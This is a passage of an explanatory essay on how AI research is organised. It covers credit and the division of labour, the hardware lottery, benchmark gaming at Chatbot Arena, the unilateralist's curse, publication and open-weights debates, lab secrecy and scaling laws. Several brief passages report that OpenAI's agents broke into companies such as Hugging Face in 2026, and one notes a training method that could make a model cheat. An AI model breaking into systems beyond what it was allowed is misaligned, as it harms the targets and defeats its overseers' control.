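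Kitcher's general formula for a method's chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *n* is the number of researchers using the method, *p* is the maximum chance and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With *N* researchers, the best number on A is *N*/2 + ln(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ)/(2*k*), or 5.97 in the example. If the methods respond quickly, about *Np*ₐ/(*p*ₐ + *p*ᵦ) researchers choose A when credit is shared. In a field of a hundred, the best number on A is 51 and about 67 would choose it under shared credit, but both divisions give practically the full 90% chance of success. In a large field, sharing credit may therefore waste a lot of effort without losing many discoveries.

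Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists reward only the first person to make a discovery. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so rewarding it would attract people to work that society hardly needs. Strevens also considered rewarding researchers for how much each adds to their project's chance of success. This would produce the best division in the example, six and four, but someone would have to measure each person's contribution, whereas the cruder priority rule requires only the date of each discovery.

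### When nobody leaves the crowd

Credit spreads people out much less well if a method needs several people to have any chance of working. Suppose that one person working alone on B in the example achieves nothing, and everything else is as before. When all ten are on A, nobody gains by leaving, and the group's chance of success stays at 58.3%. But if a professor and a student moved to B together, each would have a 7.7% chance of the prize instead of 5.8%, and the group would settle with eight on A and two on B. Kitcher therefore saw some value in autocratic laboratory heads, who can take their students with them.

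Unpopular methods in AI may need computing power as well as people. An academic with four GPUs can try out an odd idea but can't learn whether it would work at the scale of a leading model. Strevens later accepted, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), that the priority rule can fail in several ways that lead to herding, in which one research programme attracts far more people than it should.

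Researchers also need to know what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easy project and a hard one of equal value. Each scientist was rewarded for what they added. When all 500 could see each other's choices, most worked on the hard project, because the easy one soon had enough people. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the scientists on a 35-by-35 surface and let each see only those within a certain distance. At a distance of 12 units, most chose the easy project. Below 7 units, when a scientist could see roughly one colleague in eight, nobody worked on the hard project.

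This result is probably less worrying for universities, since preprints show fairly quickly what their researchers have been doing. Frontier labs that keep their methods secret could easily duplicate each other's work for months. Romero, another philosopher, adds that the case for the priority rule assumes that published findings are reliable, even though the rule gives scientists little reason to check them.

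### The hardware lottery

Neural networks are programs, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn by adjusting the strength of many connections. Nearly all leading AI systems now use them, but they were unpopular for decades. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) points out that most of the necessary ideas existed long before the field took them up. Researchers invented backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each connection, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had applied it to the type of network that later transformed image recognition. Most of the field didn't consider deep networks (those with many layers) promising until about two decades later.

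Hooker attributes the delay largely to the available computers. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors were poor at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks need. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI researchers favoured, suited systems built from logical rules. Several teams built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the machines had too few buyers to pay for improving them.

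Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video game graphics. Drawing graphics and training neural networks both require many simple calculations at once, so in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

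People who trust unplanned research can argue that it handled neural networks well. Neural networks had poor prospects on the computers of 1990, so most researchers were right to work on something else, while a stubborn minority kept the method alive until better hardware arrived. The geologist Alexander du Toit similarly kept defending continental drift when most geologists rejected it. But the better hardware was developed because people wanted better video games, and without that demand the wait could have been much longer.

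Kitcher also models a method's prospects as fixed, but in AI they depend on what people have used before. A popular method gets better chips, better software and more students who know how to use it, which makes it the better choice for the next researcher. Hooker expects this problem to grow as chips become more specialised. Designing one typically takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers build for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

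*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the lottery as both helpful and risky. Concentrating on what current chips do well can speed up progress, as it did when neural networks moved to GPUs. But it can also commit the field to transformers, the network design behind most language models, and lead it to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates a passage by repeatedly refining the whole of it.

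### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of narrowing in 1.84 million arXiv papers posted up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers by their vocabulary and used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into 557 usable topics. They then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by combinations of the two.

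On the measures that account for evenness, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off around 2017, but did not clearly fall, even though deep learning was becoming dominant. In random samples of 1,000 papers each, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, recommendation systems and advertising, while academics worked more on health, law and ethics.

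The comparison of individual organisations is less convincing. Klinger and colleagues studied 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each published. Companies were narrower in most estimates, but only 5 of 18 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the narrowest organisations were elite universities, including MIT and Stanford, which suggests that academic freedom does not guarantee variety, though these estimates were also very uncertain.

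The field has changed a lot since 2020. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five leading venues from 2017 to 2025. At one language-processing venue, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, the leading topic there until about 2019, stopped growing, and smaller specialities stayed the same size while the venue expanded. These counts probably exaggerate how much research has narrowed, because "large language models" covers many different ideas, and someone who still works on translation may now use a language model and be counted under that heading.

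Companies have most of the resources needed for deep learning, the popular method. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning.

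High prices could make research more diverse if academics who cannot afford large models turned to other methods, but the credit system gives them a reason not to. Papers that involve companies receive about twice as many citations as other papers, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), so an academic may gain more by collaborating with a company than by trying a different method. Companies also choose projects partly for revenue, which the models of Kitcher and Strevens leave out. Klinger and colleagues describe economic models in which firms race towards whatever pays soonest and neglect research with larger benefits later.

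### How well the signals work

Researchers who adjust to each other's results need a way to tell which results are good, and in AI they rely heavily on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks helped drive out older methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, which faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. More data and computing power reliably raise a deep network's score, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish will choose to improve a deep network.

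*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type in a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and a statistical formula turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

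Entering many versions of a model and publishing the best result would inflate scores even if all the versions were the same. When Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best result would gain about 20 points on average from luck alone.

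The big companies also received more of the Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. In an experiment, raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which competes in the Arena and thought its models were being shown to voters too rarely. However, anyone could repeat the test with identical copies. The researchers' proposed remedies, which include publishing every score and limiting private entries, would need only the organisers' agreement.

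Polanyi's argument relies on scientists judging each other's work, and reading that work takes time. At three reviews per paper, the 2025 submissions to NeurIPS alone would need about 65,000 reviews. Reviewers who are too busy to read closely are like the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's model who can see only a small part of what the others are doing.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions at each of its last two meetings and listed 1,665 for 2027. Its programme committee said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Every submission is public and names its authors, one of whom must explain the work on video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.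 A video takes much longer to fake than a few pages of text, and public submission means that careless work can hurt its authors' reputations. Submissions still roughly doubled under these rules, but the rules may make it easier for reviewers to sort them.

### Whether AI tools make scientists more alike

If thousands of researchers take advice from the same few AI models, they may end up with the same ideas. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) draws on Messeri and Crockett's distinction between a monoculture of knowers, in which scientists have similar standpoints, and a monoculture of knowing, in which they use similar methods. AI tools could encourage a monoculture of knowing by favouring questions suited to numbers and large datasets.

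Experiments outside science give the worry some support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews studies in which ChatGPT helped individuals write more creative stories but made the stories more alike as a group, and in which people who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas. In the paper's own test, AI agents given whole research projects used a variety of methods and reached consistent results, but were more vulnerable when interpreting them.

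The diversity of published science has changed little so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary of scientific papers overlaps. Diversity in physics and mathematics barely changed after 2022. Computer science papers did become more alike, but their most common terms suggest that researchers were moving into deep learning and generative AI, as they have moved into new subjects before. The measure may miss small changes, because two papers picked at random share almost no vocabulary. Still, interest in AI as a research subject seems to have narrowed computer science more than the use of AI tools has narrowed science as a whole.

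### Good judgement or herding

Large neural networks may attract so many researchers because they work well. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the most successful methods in AI had repeatedly been general ones that make use of growing computing power. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but systems that relied on large-scale search or learning eventually overtook theirs. The lesson was bitter because many researchers had spent years on the losing approach. Later developments have supported Sutton's argument, since every frontier lab now trains large neural networks with enormous computing power.

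Sutton and Hooker disagree less than they seem to. Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation, and Hooker asks which methods a particular kind of computer runs efficiently. *The Bitter Lesson* justifies preferring methods that improve with more computing power, but it does not show that the transformer is the best such method or that almost everyone should work on it.

The narrowing studies cannot settle this, because they measure how concentrated research is without determining how concentrated it should be. In the ten-researcher example, if Method B's maximum chance were 2% instead of 30%, the best division would put all ten on Method A. An outsider who saw this could not tell whether the researchers were herding or had divided their work in the best way.

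A fairer test would give a neglected method suitable chips, well-tuned software and as much computing power as its popular rival. The result would show whether hardware and habit had held the method back or its critics had been right. Few people outside the large companies could afford to run this test at full scale, and the companies have little reason to publish the results.

Funders could look for herding more cheaply. They could award some grants by lottery to equally good applicants who work on popular and unpopular methods, then compare what the extra money produced. If researchers are herding, the money should achieve more on the unpopular methods, just as the eighth researcher on A would have achieved more on B. The results would take years and might depend on a few rare successes, so the lottery would have to be large. Funders could also compare the methods' scores on new tests that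 nobody has trained for, to see whether the popular method is better or has only adapted to the usual benchmarks.

Until someone does this, there is a strong case for the field's overall direction but a much weaker one for how concentrated it is now. The long neglect of neural networks shows that most researchers can be wrong about a method's future, and that a small minority may be enough to preserve the method. Funding more such minorities would cost little compared with training a leading model.

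### The people outside the calculation

All these models assume that solving the problem is good. Kitcher noted that a society has other aims besides knowledge and must decide how much to spend on each, but his calculations leave out any harm from a discovery. In the ten-researcher example, suppose a success by Method A harms people outside the field enough to make it worth only half as much as a success by Method B. The two methods then have equal value, and the best division is five and five. But the prize has not changed, so eight researchers still choose A. If the harm were greater than the benefit, nobody should work on A, but eight researchers would still choose it for the credit.

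Better leaderboards and fairer peer review would not correct this, because they help researchers find what works, not what is safe for others. The companies that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 had no say in the research that produced those agents. Polanyi thought a society that came to abhor some branch of science could stop it but not steer it. His own example makes that an uncomfortable choice. He and Russell failed to foresee that relativity would be used to make a bomb, which killed people who had no part in the research.

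## What publishing, delaying and withholding results do to the field

Researchers who worry about what others will do with a discovery can decide who sees it and when. Most AI researchers publish by default, since publication earns them credit and lets outsiders find faults and uses that the original team missed. Some prefer staged release, publishing a result or model in steps so that people can look for harms before the next step. Others would withhold certain results altogether, because nobody can recall a method or model weights once strangers have copied them.

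A team can also publish an idea and keep the code private, or report how well a model performs without explaining how it works. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that these kinds of openness have different effects.

Sharing algorithms and code lets more people use them at almost no extra cost and saves other labs from repeating the work. Bostrom thought a lab that chose to share more would probably speed up the field a little. A rule forcing every lab to share might not, because companies that could not profit from their ideas might spend less on research.

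He worried more that sharing would make the race closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more labs end up near the front. Suppose that making a very advanced system safe takes six months of work, which can only start once the rest of the system is finished. A lab a year ahead can do the work and keep its lead. A lab only two months ahead would have to give up first place to do it, and with enough rivals close behind, at least one would probably go ahead without the safety work.

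Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques as long as it reveals little else. Openness about capabilities and plans is harder to judge. It helps governments and the public prepare and requires no technical detail, but it also shows labs how close their rivals are, which can make a race more dangerous.

Some people want AI labs to be open so that no small group can monopolise advanced AI. A lab could share its work now and stop before sharing becomes dangerous, but Bostrom pointed out that a policy the lab can reverse does not guarantee that no small group will do so. OpenAI's history supports his point. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had wanted to put AI in as many hands as possible, but the lab later became secretive.

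### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A paper can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out who gains more. They asked whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. The attackers who gain most are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe then asked whether a good defence exists and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

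In computer security, publication often favours defenders. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker, who can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw even if nobody had published it.

Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Owners could protect themselves completely only by giving up master keys. The imbalance between helping attackers and helping defenders is extreme for nuclear weapons, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

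Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be hard to fix because it exploits people's habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes is only a partial solution. Researchers at the University of Washington built a detector for Grover, their fake news generator, and found that the articles it let through were harder to catch. An attacker with a copy of the detector could publish only those articles. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring ordinary people's calls.

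They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the ordinary benefits of science, so their conclusion is not a general case for secrecy. But it does mean that AI researchers cannot simply share security researchers' confidence in disclosure.

Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the result comes out even if none of them wanted it to.

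### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that care only about the common good will still publish too much if each decides alone, for reasons Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result and all of them ought to withhold it. Each judges the danger independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one group publishes, which is enough to make the result public. For *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance of publication is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With twenty groups, it rises to 88%.

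The most optimistic group in the example decides for everybody, even though none of the groups is selfish or biased. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

The groups could agree to publish only when enough of them approve. This table shows how often they would publish under four rules.

| Approvals needed | Harmful result (each group 10% likely to approve) | Plainly good result (each 90% likely) | Good result that looks risky (each 40% likely) |
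|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | almost 100% | 99% |
| Three | 7% | almost 100% | 83% |
| Six, a majority | 0.015% | 99.8% | 17% |
| All ten | almost 0% | 35% | 0.01% |

A majority vote almost eliminates mistaken publication and almost never blocks a plainly good result. But it would suppress five out of six good results that look risky to most groups. If all ten groups must approve, any one of them can block publication, and at least one would wrongly block a plainly good result 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

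In the example, requiring three approvals stops most harmful publications and loses few good ones. The best threshold in a real field would depend on how common harmful results are and how much worse publishing one is than suppressing a good one.

The calculation also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always reached the same verdict, voting would not help, because a harmful result would get out 10% of the time under every rule in the table.

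To hold a vote, the groups must first find out who else has the result, and asking around may spread what they want to hide. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a correction that each group can make alone, which is to assume that it is the most optimistic and publish only if the benefit looks well above zero. In their model, where a typical error in judging the benefit is one unit, two groups should each require an estimated benefit of 0.54 units, and four groups should each require one unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a later reply, also stresses that whether the curse applies to an agent depends on how it reasons. This is true in the model, but a real group has to guess how many others have its result and how good its own judgement is.

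Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have made history go better, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for America, most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than the ones who did damage. They add that scholars were once too deferential, whereas scientists now win prizes for being first. Rewarding whoever publishes first therefore strengthens the unilateralist's curse in AI research, because the group that misjudges the danger also gets the credit.

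### Physicists and the uranium papers

In January 1939, German chemists reported that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in America and Europe not to publish measurements of these neutrons. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in March and April, and the New York physicists then published too. In April, German physicists told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

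The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had also noticed the extra neutrons and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors describe this as a unilateral act that set off Britain's bomb project, though other physicists in Britain soon reached the same conclusion without him. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

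Secrecy lasted longer in 1940, when the war had made the danger obvious. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium, and authors agreed not to publish the sensitive ones. They kept their claim to priority because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and printed many of them after the war. Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor. A German team tested impure graphite and wrongly ruled graphite out, though historians disagree about how much this set back the German project.

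Withholding results can also alert outsiders to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Breit had advantages that AI researchers lack. The physicists were few, they mostly knew each other, and they published through journals whose editors could hold a paper back, whereas anyone can post an AI paper online in a day.

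### GPT-2 and the recommendations that followed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generated unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so it first released only a small version and then published larger ones over several months. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

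Critics borrowed arguments from computer security too. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that researchers needed open access to guard against them.

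The students showed that a delay may not last long once a team has described its method. But they were more skilled than most people who want to write fake reviews, and anyone without their skills still had to wait until the students published.

OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019. It reported no strong evidence of misuse and said that its detector recognised about 95% of the model's text. These findings don't show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never dangerous enough to need one. Fake text that fools people is hard to count, and a detector with that accuracy would still miss about 50,000 of every million fake texts.

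The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. It asked authors to disclose more in their papers about possible harms, and research leaders to consider those harms early and praise people who pointed them out. It also asked conferences to make harms part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

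Advice of this kind improves each group's judgement but leaves the group to decide whether to publish. In the ten-group example, halving every group's chance of a mistake, from 10% to 5%, lowers the chance of a harmful publication only from 65% to 40%. A conference that rejects a paper cannot take its preprint offline. In the early 2000s, a group of biology journals agreed to screen papers for material especially prone to misuse. They had more control than conferences do because biologists then seldom published anywhere else first.

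### How companies closed their research

Competition between companies has restricted publication far more than worries about misuse have. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. Google adopted a new policy in early 2023, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI. Under the policy, its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report described in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

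By early 2024 Google had revealed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic told Albergotti that it still published all its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Anthropic's policy is close to what Bostrom's analysis would recommend for methods, although the company gave a commercial reason. But the company may also be withholding the information about capabilities that Bostrom thought would help society prepare.

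Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules further. Seven current and former scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release anything like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, so readily.

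Selective publication harms forecasters more than a six-month embargo, which does little harm if the papers then come out in full. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back results in which Google's models performed poorly, along with work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. If companies publish mainly their successes, outsiders will think today's systems are more reliable than they are, and may also underestimate what is coming if companies hide their newest systems.

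Staged release became common again in 2026, but companies now release a model to selected customers first, rather than releasing small versions before large ones. Google initially limited its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected cybersecurity workers, and Anthropic has given Claude Mythos Preview to only a few organisations, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved access "customer by customer", as Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

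This gives defenders a head start, which OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 by model size did not. Because the company keeps the weights, it can also withdraw access if something goes wrong. But outsiders have little chance to check the company's claims. Google itself published the test results for Argon. Restricted access also protects profits. Xataka reported that OpenAI shut down a campaign in October to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed the campaign partly on people linked to the Chinese lab Moonshot.

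### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators could tell the public what labs leave out, if the labs let them. In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals.

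Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

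One difficulty is that a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, a new training method could be valuable to competitors and also cause a model to cheat.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, ran into some of these problems when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that their wish not to deter labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

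That admission is more worrying than the redactions, because readers can't tell where an evaluator softened a sentence in the hope of being invited back. Redactions are at least visible, as in METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic. More than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. The September accord between the White House and the labs endorsed independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Until someone else sets the terms, each lab chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them.

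### The case for open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the American government not to restrict models with downloadable weights. The letter had 25 signatories at first, according to Fortune (2026), and 235 by early August, by Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The companies were reacting to the success of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering a ban on such models.

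The signatories argued that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies use advanced models without depending on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights, but said that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They thought that defenders needed models as capable as their attackers', and that many independent researchers would find more faults than one company's staff.

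Google and OpenAI both signed, although they keep their strongest models closed. The two positions are largely consistent, because the signatories saw open models mainly as cheap tools for everyday work and expected companies to use frontier models for the hardest problems. They also did not promise to publish their training data or methods.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Three days later it published a reply in which Amodei said the company had never wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Center for AI Safety,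 a research and advocacy group, also wrote in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that the balance generally favoured attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have different answers for different dangers. When an AI model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maker can usually patch it, so the signatories have a good case for giving defenders capable models, at least if the defenders get them first. The case is weaker for biological dangers, because nobody can make the human body resistant to a new pathogen in a few weeks. Testing each model for particular dangers would account for this difference better than a general rule for or against open weights. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, one of the first to sign, sells the chips people use to run open ones.

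### What secrecy hides, and from whom

Labs that withhold their methods hope to slow imitators, but the delay seems fairly short. By spring 2026, the leading American labs had been publishing less for about three years. That spring, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Amodei thinks Chinese labs can get within a few months of American ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

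These figures do not show how much secrecy achieved. Chinese labs also had fewer advanced chips, which may account for much of the gap, but the gap might have been even smaller if American labs had published their methods. ChatGPT was built on the ideas in the transformer paper, which suggests that publishing a major idea can help a competitor a great deal. In Bostrom's example, the safety work takes six months, so a delay of even a few months would still be useful, but only if the leading lab spent the time on safety.

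There is more direct evidence that secrecy hides progress. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models had become the least transparent (A News, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026). In November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models considerably stronger than their public ones, according to a Ukrainian summary (Головне в Україні, *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*). An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was also unreleased, and the public learned what it could do because of the attack.

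Forecasters can account for unreleased progress by assuming that labs have a constant lead over their public models, such as six months. This works as long as the real lead stays about the same. If AI starts to speed up research inside the labs, the lead could grow while the public trend looks steady, and forecasts would have their largest errors during the period when accuracy matters most.

Imitators mostly need a lab's methods, or enough of a model's outputs to train on, while forecasters mostly need to know how well the newest models perform and how quickly they are improving. Labs currently sell outputs to almost anyone, which makes it possible to train other models on them (distillation), but withhold many results from unreleased models. They could tell forecasters much more without revealing their methods, as OpenAI did when it published figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly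 a model predicts text.

Even a bare performance figure helps rivals somewhat, because it shows that a large improvement is possible and worth paying for. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred something similar about the atomic bomb in 1942, when he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. A lab could give rivals less help by publishing its figures a few months late, or by showing them early to evaluators who are free to warn the public.

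## Two views of whether AI progress can be foreseen

Forecasters disagree about how to use data on AI performance. Better data would not end the disagreement, even if every frontier lab published its figures on the day it measured them. Those who trust measured trends point out that several have held for years while the methods behind them changed. Doubters reply that a trend covers only what people already know how to measure.

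### Scaling laws

The most regular trend is in training loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text (it is the logarithm of perplexity). Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss falls as a model gets more parameters (weights) and more tokens to learn from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

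*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited training text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to two DeepMind models that took about the same computing power to train.

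| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The formula favours a smaller model trained on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to check this, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. But the formula gives only the loss, so nobody could have used it to calculate the gain in exam score.

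A smooth scaling curve can also be wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier experiments had used smaller models and a training schedule that made short runs look worse than they were. Other labs had followed the earlier advice for about two years and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Researchers at Epoch AI later could not reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' exact constants, though their own fit still supported equal growth.

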